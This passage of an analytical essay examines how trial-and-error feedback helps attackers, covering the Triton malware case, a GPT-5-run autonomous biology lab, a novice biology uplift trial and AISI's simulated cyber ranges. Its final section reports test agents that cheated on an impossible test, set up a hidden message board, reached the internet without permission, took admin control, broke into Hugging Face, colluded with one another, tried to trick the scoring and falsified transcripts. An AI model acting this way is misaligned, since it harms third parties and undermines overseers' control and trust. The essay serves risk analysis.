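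The June shutdown was therefore evidence of the attack that nobody had yet recognized, as the soil and air around Aum's compound were before anybody tested a sample. It became much more informative once there was a second shutdown to compare it with. It also gave the attackers a chance to learn, because they would have had reason to suspect that their work had stopped the plant, and they had about two months before the next shutdown. Either they did not understand what had gone wrong, or they corrected one error and met another. Aum's members had also found that they could see a trial had failed without knowing why.

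The investigation exposed the attackers' malware, Triton, and ended their operation in Saudi Arabia. Security companies published analyses of Triton in December 2017 so that other owners could check their own plants. About 18,000 other sites used the same type of safety device, according to Cary and Cebul, although the attackers would have had to modify the malware for each new target. In 2022 the United States unsealed criminal charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment also alleges that he and others tried and failed to break into an American refinery company in 2018, even after Triton had become public.

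Simply gathering information on a live system can have the same effect. Cary and Cebul mention a 2014 case in which defenders reportedly found spying software because it had accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant.

### When failed attempts are the visible ones

In the first section's illustrative model, every attempt had the same chance of exposing the plan, whether it worked or not. The Triton case suggests that this understates the risk of exposure when an attacker's mistakes cause the target to shut down.

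If failed attempts carry a higher risk of being stopped, a well-informed actor's chance of success falls considerably, and a poorly informed actor's falls far more. Suppose again that a plan has ten steps and that each successful attempt carries a 1% risk of being stopped, but that each failed attempt carries a 50% risk. The table compares this with a 1% risk for every attempt.

| Chance that an attempt works | Plan with retries, 1% risk for every attempt | Plan with retries, 50% risk after a failure | Fixed plan, 1% risk for every attempt |
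|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 53% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Retrying still beats a fixed plan in both rows. But an actor who is right only half the time, and so was expected to benefit most from feedback, goes from very probable success to almost certain failure. When failures are conspicuous, feedback can replace only a small part of the missing knowledge.

The target's design partly determines how noticeable a failure is. The failed step in the Kyiv attack left its traces in code, and Slowik published his account of its purpose more than two years later. In Saudi Arabia, engineers had designed the safety system to fail in a way that protects the plant, so the attacker's mistake stopped the machinery and the owner had to explain why.

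An attacker who expects this has a strong reason to make the mistakes somewhere else first. Cary and Cebul think that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, could help by building a model of a particular plant to rehearse on. They expect it to reduce the number of failed attacks by the most capable groups, but not to help less skilled ones. As with Stuxnet, the attackers would first need information from the real plant, in this case its operating records. Cary and Cebul therefore recommend that plant owners protect those records better, and that the US government employ specialists to search industrial networks for intruders during the long period when the intruders are still gathering information.

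## GPT-5 in an automated biology laboratory

GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, designed tens of thousands of small experiments over six months to make a harmless process cheaper. The laboratory's owners wanted the experiments, and a failed attempt wasted a few drops of liquid, whereas the attackers in Saudi Arabia made their mistakes on a working plant, which shut down. The laboratory results give some idea of how much an AI can improve a physical process through feedback when nobody is trying to stop it.

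Smith, Wong and colleagues report the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They are current or former employees of OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company that runs the Boston laboratory. The two companies paid for the study.

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture contains machinery extracted from cells, DNA that encodes the protein, and chemicals that supply energy and building material.

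Cell-free protein synthesis suits learning by trial because it is fast and hard to improve by reasoning alone. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Scientific American that nobody has to put DNA into a cell and wait for the cell to grow. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), small changes to the mixture can matter, but it isn't always obvious whether they will help or harm. GPT-5 therefore often had to search for the right correction by trying different changes.

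### One round of the loop

GPT-5 worked in large batches. It specified 78 mixtures for each plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells, and the robots made four copies of each mixture. Software first checked every design against the ingredients in stock and the volumes the robots could handle. Some designs failed this check, so GPT-5 produced twice as many as the team planned to run.

The robots then mixed the ingredients and left them to react, usually for about 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much protein each well contained from the well's brightness. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes interpreting the results and designed the next batch.

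The automated check could show that the robots could make a mixture, but not how much protein it would yield, so it was not a rehearsal of the kind Stuxnet's makers used. The team also had a second language model review the designs, acting as a senior scientist. Some of the best mixtures came from designs this reviewer had given low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds when the team picked designs without scoring them. As far as this comparison shows, nobody could predict which designs would do well.

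Smith and colleagues number the six rounds from 0 to 5:

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What was new | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No examples or earlier results (zero-shot) | Starting point, with noisy measurements |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of Step 0 | Cheaper mixtures, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Cheaper mixtures, higher yield |
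| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | A computer, the internet, a rival team's paper, fuller data, new DNA and better cell extract | Large improvement in cost and yield |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results of Step 3 | Further improvement in both |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Designs selected by grading GPT-5's reasoning | Similar cost per litre, much higher yield |

The six steps used 480 plates in total. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures, although their figures for the separate steps add up to only 28,008. OpenAI's post gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, and the paper also uses these larger totals in its discussion. Neither explains the difference. The larger totals probably include plates that the laboratory ran outside the six steps, perhaps to test the staff's improvements. Both counts work out at about 62 mixtures per plate, which suggests that the extra hundred plates were much like the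 rest.

### From the first guesses to the final mixtures

The best final mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram of the best previously published mixture. That earlier mixture comes from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Northwestern University that first appeared as a preprint in August 2025. The study's headline figure was about $60 a gram, but it leaves out the cell extract and the DNA, which are by far the most expensive parts. Smith and colleagues added the cost of these to get $698.

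Both totals come from tests in small tubes, but GPT-5's loop ran on plates, where the mixtures get less oxygen and make much less protein. On plates, Olsen and colleagues' mixture yielded roughly 0.25 grams of protein a litre, which at $1,676 a litre works out to about $6,700 a gram.

The cost per gram on plates fell at every step. OpenAI reports that in Step 3, as soon as GPT-5 had a computer and a web browser, it proposed many mixtures that beat the older one on plates. The best of its first 7,502 mixtures therefore probably cost more than $6,700 a gram. One of the final mixtures cost about $1,800 a gram on plates, which is probably no more than about 27% of the first result.

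GPT-5 had no measurements to work from for its first result, in Step 0, but it had thousands of tries at once, and only the best of them counted. A one-shot plan would have had to rely on one mixture. GPT-5 also drew on decades of published experiments, as AI models that design antibodies do.

Yields on plates predicted yields in tubes imperfectly. The $422 mixture yielded only 0.29 grams a litre on plates, barely more than the older mixture. Another mixture yielded 0.78 grams a litre on plates but was only the fifth cheapest in tubes. Staff retested some mixtures in tubes by hand, and without those tests they would have had little reason to prefer the eventual winner.

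### Other reasons for the improvement

GPT-5 depended on people to make its measurements usable. Its notes on the first plates recorded that wells with identical contents varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, then diluted some and changed others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%. Averaging four wells halves the random error, so the error in each result fell from about 20% to about 8.5%. Before these changes, GPT-5 could hardly have distinguished a 10% improvement from random error.

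Staff also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and after Step 2 they changed the DNA and improved the way they made the extract. The largest performance gain came in Step 3, which coincided with those improvements, the new software tools and the rival paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that these simultaneous changes make it hard to say what caused the gains.

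Part of the final saving may not have come from GPT-5's choices. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the older mixture. That mixture contained 30% extract, while the six best new ones each contained 25% and also had less DNA. The laboratory's standard procedure added fixed amounts of both, which suggests that people set those amounts. Going by the published figures, the new mixture cost about $390 a litre less than the old one, and roughly five-sixths of that saving came from using less extract and DNA.

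GPT-5 still had to find chemicals that worked well with less extract. The yield rose by 27%, which accounts for about half of the 40% saving. But Smith and colleagues compared their yield with the yield Olsen and colleagues had reported from their own laboratory, so some of the gain could come from differences in the extract. Olsen and colleagues found that their mixture performed reliably at three sites, which makes it less likely that such differences had a very large effect.

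Some of GPT-5's predictions were good. Before it saw the rival paper, it suggested several cheap ingredients that the Northwestern team had also found to be important. But it used its new ingredients sparingly in Step 2 and used them more in Step 3, when it had the paper. The paper summarised the lessons from testing 1,231 mixtures, so GPT-5 was learning from another laboratory's experiments as well as its own. An AI developing something that nobody had tried before would have no such paper to read.

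The Northwestern team had used feedback too. They ran 43 rounds averaging 29 mixtures each, which they chose using statistical methods, a machine-learning tool and their own expertise. This took about 175 hours of laboratory work. GPT-5 used 24 times as many mixtures in six rounds. People had already made most of the progress on the cost of chemicals with far fewer trials, but this doesn't show that they learn more from each experiment, because further savings may be harder to find once the obvious ones have gone.

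Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an investment firm's summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, credits the result to constant iteration rather than superior intelligence. This explanation would fit the claim that feedback reduces the need for foresight, but the study could not test it because it had no comparison group, such as a human team or an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots and number of plates. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, warns against crediting AI alone with the gains. Shetty told him she doubts laboratory experiments will ever become unnecessary.

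### What the laboratory provided

The conditions in Boston were close to ideal for learning by trial and error. Each attempt used 20 microlitres of liquid, and the laboratory could repeat it as often as needed. Each well produced a numerical result, so even small improvements in a mixture were visible. Aum Shinrikyo's members could not see partial progress in their biological attacks in this way.

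Mistakes also did little damage. Smith and colleagues found fundamental design errors on only two of the 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 overfilled the wells to make room for extra ingredients, and staff then tightened the automated check to prevent a repeat. On the other, a unit conversion error left the wells with only two sugars, so they produced no protein. This error spoiled a single plate, whereas a mistake with units destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter.

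The experiments took a lot of human labour. Eight of the paper's authors prepared materials and moved them on and off the robots, and others made the extract and DNA, wrote the robots' instructions and monitored the equipment remotely. GPT-5 suggested more than twenty new ingredients but could use only those the staff managed to buy. It also proposed various enzymes, but the staff could not find most of them for sale. An AI with a hidden aim would have needed the same cooperation, and somebody could have asked what each request was for.

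The companies also had an unusually complete record, because every design was saved as a file before the robots carried it out and GPT-5 recorded its reasons in notes. Such a record would be excellent evidence for an investigator, but nobody could have studied the reasoning behind 29,527 mixtures one at a time. The automated check covered every design, but only for compliance with the rules on ingredients, volumes and layout.

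Even with robots, the last three feedback steps took two months, or about 20 days each, although most reactions needed less than a day. The remaining time presumably went on preparing materials, running large batches on equipment shared with other work, and analysing the results. At that pace, ten consecutive steps would take over six months, which would leave human overseers time to react.

The improvements carried over only partly to other proteins. Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make twelve other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The researchers expect some proteins to need further rounds of optimisation. The original loop had optimised the mixture for a single green protein, so every new target may need some feedback of its own.

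### Novices with an AI adviser

Few people have access to a robotic laboratory. A more common fear is that an AI will guide an untrained person, who would do the robots' work by hand and describe the results in place of instrument readings. While studying Aum, Danzig came to believe that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, which suggests that guiding an untrained person this way would be difficult.

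*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. GPT-5 was one of these models for the last two weeks of the trial.

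The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The trial therefore measured the value of AI advice to people who could see their failures, ask what had gone wrong and try again.

The main measure of success was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without AI help (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

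So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI may have more than doubled people's chances or cut them by about a quarter. The estimated probability that it helped at all was 85.5%.

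More detailed results also point to a modest benefit. People with AI help were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI help, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI seems to have helped people get started and advance further, but it did not help many more of them finish.

The records of their conversations suggest some reasons. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but in one task they often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI help made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Beginners also have trouble recognising a wrong answer or knowing what to ask next. The AI could respond only to what people told or showed it, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded a picture. Both groups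 rated YouTube as the most helpful source, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look.

The two studies set very different tasks, so they don't show that AI feedback works through robots and fails through people. GPT-5 began with a process that already worked in many laboratories and made it cheaper, and any saving counted as progress. The novices had to get unfamiliar procedures to work, and they counted as successful only if they completed several. A robot might also have struggled with those procedures, and novices might have done quite well if they had only needed to test small changes to a working mixture.

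The trial also gives some evidence that a lack of hands-on experience is a smaller barrier than Hong and colleagues expected. They thought growing cells would be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI succeeded.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real project would be. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and they measured the participants' samples. Participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project or work in secret. On the other hand, participants received only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old.

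### Advice that nobody has to carry out

AI models do much better on tests that score only their advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that human experts scored 44% on questions about failed biology experiments, while the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs.

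The Institute also found that non-experts with AI help had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible procedure for a task involving viruses, compared with people who had only the internet. This odds ratio is not directly comparable with the 1.42 in the novice trial, which is a ratio of probabilities, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that AI helps people more with writing a plan than with carrying one out.

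One likely explanation is that a test question already contains much of the diagnosis. Someone has noticed the problem, decided which details matter, and described them accurately or taken a suitable photograph. A beginner at the bench has to do all this first, and may not realise anything is wrong until a sample fails days later.

The Institute's own laboratory studies suggest that AI is more useful in practice, so they raise more concern about security. The Institute reports that novices with an AI model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has published no figures for this. The link between use and success might also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and succeed more often, however good the answers are. Hong and colleagues looked for the same relationship in the cell-growing task. Their estimate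 pointed in the same direction but was too imprecise to distinguish a benefit from no effect.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei worries more about an AI that leads a person of average ability through a complicated process over weeks or months than about one that supplies facts. The AI would help the person fix problems as they arose, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer. His argument allows for failed attempts, so it doesn't depend on the AI foreseeing everything.

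The eight-week novice trial is the closest public test of that arrangement. Its results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a beginner's chances of success on a typical task by more than roughly two and a half. They are much weaker evidence about newer models that make fewer mistakes, or about people trained well enough to catch the mistakes that remain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

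Guidance over weeks also takes a long series of conversations, so a company that monitors its model has many more chances to recognise a dangerous purpose than it would with a single question.

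## AI agents against a simulated industrial control system

Unlike a novice with an AI adviser, an AI agent attacking a computer network can carry out each step and read the result itself, which may take only seconds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far agents get when attacking simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial controls, the kind of equipment that Stuxnet and Triton targeted.

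### Two simulated networks

Experts build these two ranges out of simulated computers with deliberate weaknesses, arranged so that each step of the attack makes the next one possible. The agent starts inside the network with a goal and works towards it one command at a time, until it succeeds or uses up its budget. AISI counts how many of the intended steps the agent completes.

Cooling Tower has seven steps, some in ordinary office computing and some in the industrial part. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network and has 32 steps and about 20 computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Both ranges always contain a route to the goal, which an attacker on a real network can't count on.

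### Results in April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the range The Last Ones but could not finish Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did about as well, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished both ranges.

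| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time, so the April failures on Cooling Tower do not prove that the earlier version could never succeed. The improvement is probably real, though, because it appeared on both ranges.

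It may also have required only a small gain in reliability. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, raising an agent's chance of getting past each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise its chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

### Why agents that could see their results got stuck

In April, Mythos Preview could read the result of every command it gave in Cooling Tower, but it still got stuck in the office part of the network. Because it got stuck there, AISI warns that the failure does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. On The Last Ones, the same version completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts. Three of those attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18.

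In the first section's retry model, an actor that nobody stops always succeeds eventually, but most attempts in April failed. This is partly because the budget was finite. More fundamentally, an agent that lacks the idea a step requires may have no chance of completing that step, however often it tries.

Agents can also mishandle the feedback they get. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they must order the tasks or repair errors they caused. AISI cautions that the record of an agent's progress does not by itself show whether the agent stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long plan. More feedback would probably not help much with either problem, though better reasoning about the feedback might.

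More direct evidence that feedback matters comes from XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems. XBOW tested how well Mythos Preview found software flaws with and without access to the running program, which let the model try things and see what happened. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, taking away the running program lowered the model's performance more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code and could in principle have been found by reading alone.

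### How much larger budgets helped

AISI gave agents a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, usually a little shorter than a word. A larger budget lets an agent respond to feedback more times within an attempt, so it can abandon a failed approach and try another.

Larger token budgets helped, but AISI says that recent models benefit disproportionately from them. On its narrower security tasks, which test one skill at a time, AISI found that agents solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, according to The Decoder's description of AISI's chart. It seems that stronger models use extra attempts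 to try something new, while weaker ones mostly repeat themselves.

Extra attempts can sometimes make up for lower skill if a model is capable enough. XBOW found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost. This roughly fits the feedback argument, but both were among the strongest models available, so we can infer little from the comparison about novices or much weaker models.

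Attempts are also cheap. In July, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Seventy attempts with DeepSeek would have cost about as much as one with Opus, but DeepSeek got less far, and repeating an attempt doesn't help if every run stalls at the same step. GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled, so quick early progress did not predict how far a model would get.

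### A network with no planted route

By December 2026 AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a commercial research company's network. It has no industrial part, so it does not directly update the Cooling Tower result, but it does show what newer models can do when nobody has prepared a route for them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that reviewers from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not found a complete route to the goal.

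OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

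Zero Energy is a clear case of successful search rather than steering along a known route. The conditions suited search extremely well because each trial was quick and cheap, and failed trials had no consequences. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A setup error also made the range easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no passwords. AISI's own review had missed the error, so even the people who build a network may not know exactly what it allows.

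The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' skill, since a larger budget or better software around the model could improve the results. But the results are not a floor for the models' chances against a real company, where the safeguards AISI switched off might be on and somebody might be watching.

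### Attacks that nobody tries to stop

The Cooling Tower and The Last Ones ranges had no defenders and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts, so they measure how well agents adapt when detection has no consequences. Zero Energy included automated protection on individual computers, but no people or AI systems responded to alerts.

Adding defenders could change the results a great deal, and an agent's speed would matter as much as its skill. If defenders had an illustrative 5% chance of finding and ending an attack in each hour it lasted, GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would have about an 11% chance of going uninterrupted. That chance would be 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours and 76% for its fastest, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. But a faster agent may also produce more alerts per hour, so the real advantage of speed could be smaller.

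Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results are no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI reports that he also expects such attacks to be detectable, but warns that this helps only if defenders react in time. An organisation that reads its alerts each morning would have many chances to find intruders who stay for weeks, as they did in Ukraine in 2022, but a five-hour overnight attack could be over before anyone looked. AISI reacted faster in July, when its monitoring flagged one of its own test agents and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

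The agents in these ranges also had no reason to avoid detection, so they may have set off more alerts than a cautious attacker would. But an agent that avoids conspicuous actions has fewer ways to learn about the network. Because detection carried no penalty, these tests cannot show how much caution would reduce alerts or limit what an agent learns.

A few evaluations have begun to put it in:

- Alias Robotics, a security company, ran attacking agents against an automated defender that changed the network's settings during the attack. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that the attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The direction is believable, but the company is promoting its own defensive technology and the range is very wide.
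- AISI set agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the originals. One basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. A basic product is a low bar, and AISI also uses more advanced monitoring, but organisations that rely on a basic one might have had evidence without detection.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the research organisation RAND, recommends including active defenders in future tests. It also reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress. If defenders end an attack but repair only part of the damage, the next attacker may start well ahead of where the first did.

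### What a simulated plant leaves out

Completing Cooling Tower shows that an agent can get through a simulated network and manipulate simulated controls, but not that a real pump would break or that a real safety system would fail to prevent it. A simulation contains only the physical effects its designers included, and they may have left out an important one, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did.

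Physical equipment also gives worse feedback. A simulated controller can report the result of a command at once, whereas a real process may take hours to respond, and the attacker may not be able to read the instruments that show the response. An agent can restart a simulation after a mistake, but a mistake in a plant may shut down the machinery and prompt engineers to investigate, as happened in Saudi Arabia.

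Understanding the machinery is still a barrier for human attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the few attacks that reach machinery are set apart by whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. Researchers at Kaspersky described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Cooling Tower is weak evidence about whether AI removes this barrier, because finishing seven prepared steps in a simulated process may require much less knowledge than understanding a particular plant.

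Anthropic describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used more realistic test equipment, a model water treatment plant that connects computer systems to a physical process. They had Claude imitate attacks on the plant. They wanted to improve its defences by finding attacks that the monitoring missed, adjusting the defences and running the same attack again.

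NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise adds people who defend the equipment. For one of these exercises, the SANS Institute prepared a working power generation system with nearly 70 physical control devices, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Sixteen teams were to defend it against live attacks and would see turbines slow down if they made mistakes. Putting AI agents on the attacking side would test both things that Cooling Tower leaves out. However, the organisers would presumably not let an attack destroy their turbines, so the exercise could show a loss of power but not whether an attack would wreck the machine.

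## AI agents that left their tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested acted against real organisations several times. They copied private code, credentials and files, but injured nobody and damaged no machinery. Unlike AISI's test ranges, which had no human defenders, these systems had owners who could notice and stop the agents, and the published dates show how long that took.

### The attack on Hugging Face

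Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one particular weakness. The test's makers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some concluded that Hugging Face might hold useful material. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to measure the models' full ability.

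OpenAI's August report on the incident says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part.

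Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first obtained data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

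Two days later, an alert about different activity led OpenAI's staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own response and found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation. On 20 July the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day. Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack and depended on comparing records from both companies.

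### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 12 May, during training, one of them left a note on a shared internal service to ask for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

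On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the test. By then there was evidence of the activity, and it had been at least partly detected, but nobody had stopped it. The situation in Japan was similar months before the subway attack.

The agents' activity overloaded the shared service on 4 July. The next day, responders took the service offline and repaired it after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

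At first, the repair blocked the agents' attempts to reach the internet. But one agent succeeded just under two days after the rebuilt service came online, and agents set up a new message board later that day. Both sides adjusted their actions in response to results, but the agents did so faster. OpenAI made its next major correction on 19 and 20 July, after the attack was over.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". That is fair, but the June alert was harder to interpret then than it looks now. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert about it is less informative than it would be elsewhere. The owners of the Saudi petrochemical plant had a similar problem interpreting their first shutdown.

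OpenAI later ran the automated review system from its public products on some of the agents' records and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what it was looking for, but the result suggests that the company had a suitable detection tool and was not using it on these agents.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

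### What the records revealed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

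These records were enough to establish roughly when each agent found the message board, which agents gave out work, and when each one joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers" and expected the results to be useful. At least one refused, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

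The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's inference that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that the agents could trick the scoring system. A company attacked by somebody else's agents will usually have only a record of their actions, as Hugging Face did, so it may misjudge their aim even if it can reconstruct what they did.

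Most of this evidence exists because the agents were learning from one another. Some risked failing their own tests to find something out for the group. Sharing results makes searching much faster. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a way in, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 agents will succeed, and the others can then copy it. As with the AI-designed antibodies, the attempts are not really independent, so the true benefit is smaller. On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, another confirmed it, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Searching in parallel gives defenders less time to respond, though it produces many more traces.

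Nobody could have read all those traces as they appeared. About 63,000 of the items were messages rather than files, and reading them at one a minute would take 1,050 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They found several errors in its work, expect there were others, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

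The record was also incomplete. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but they could have missed a more skilful one.

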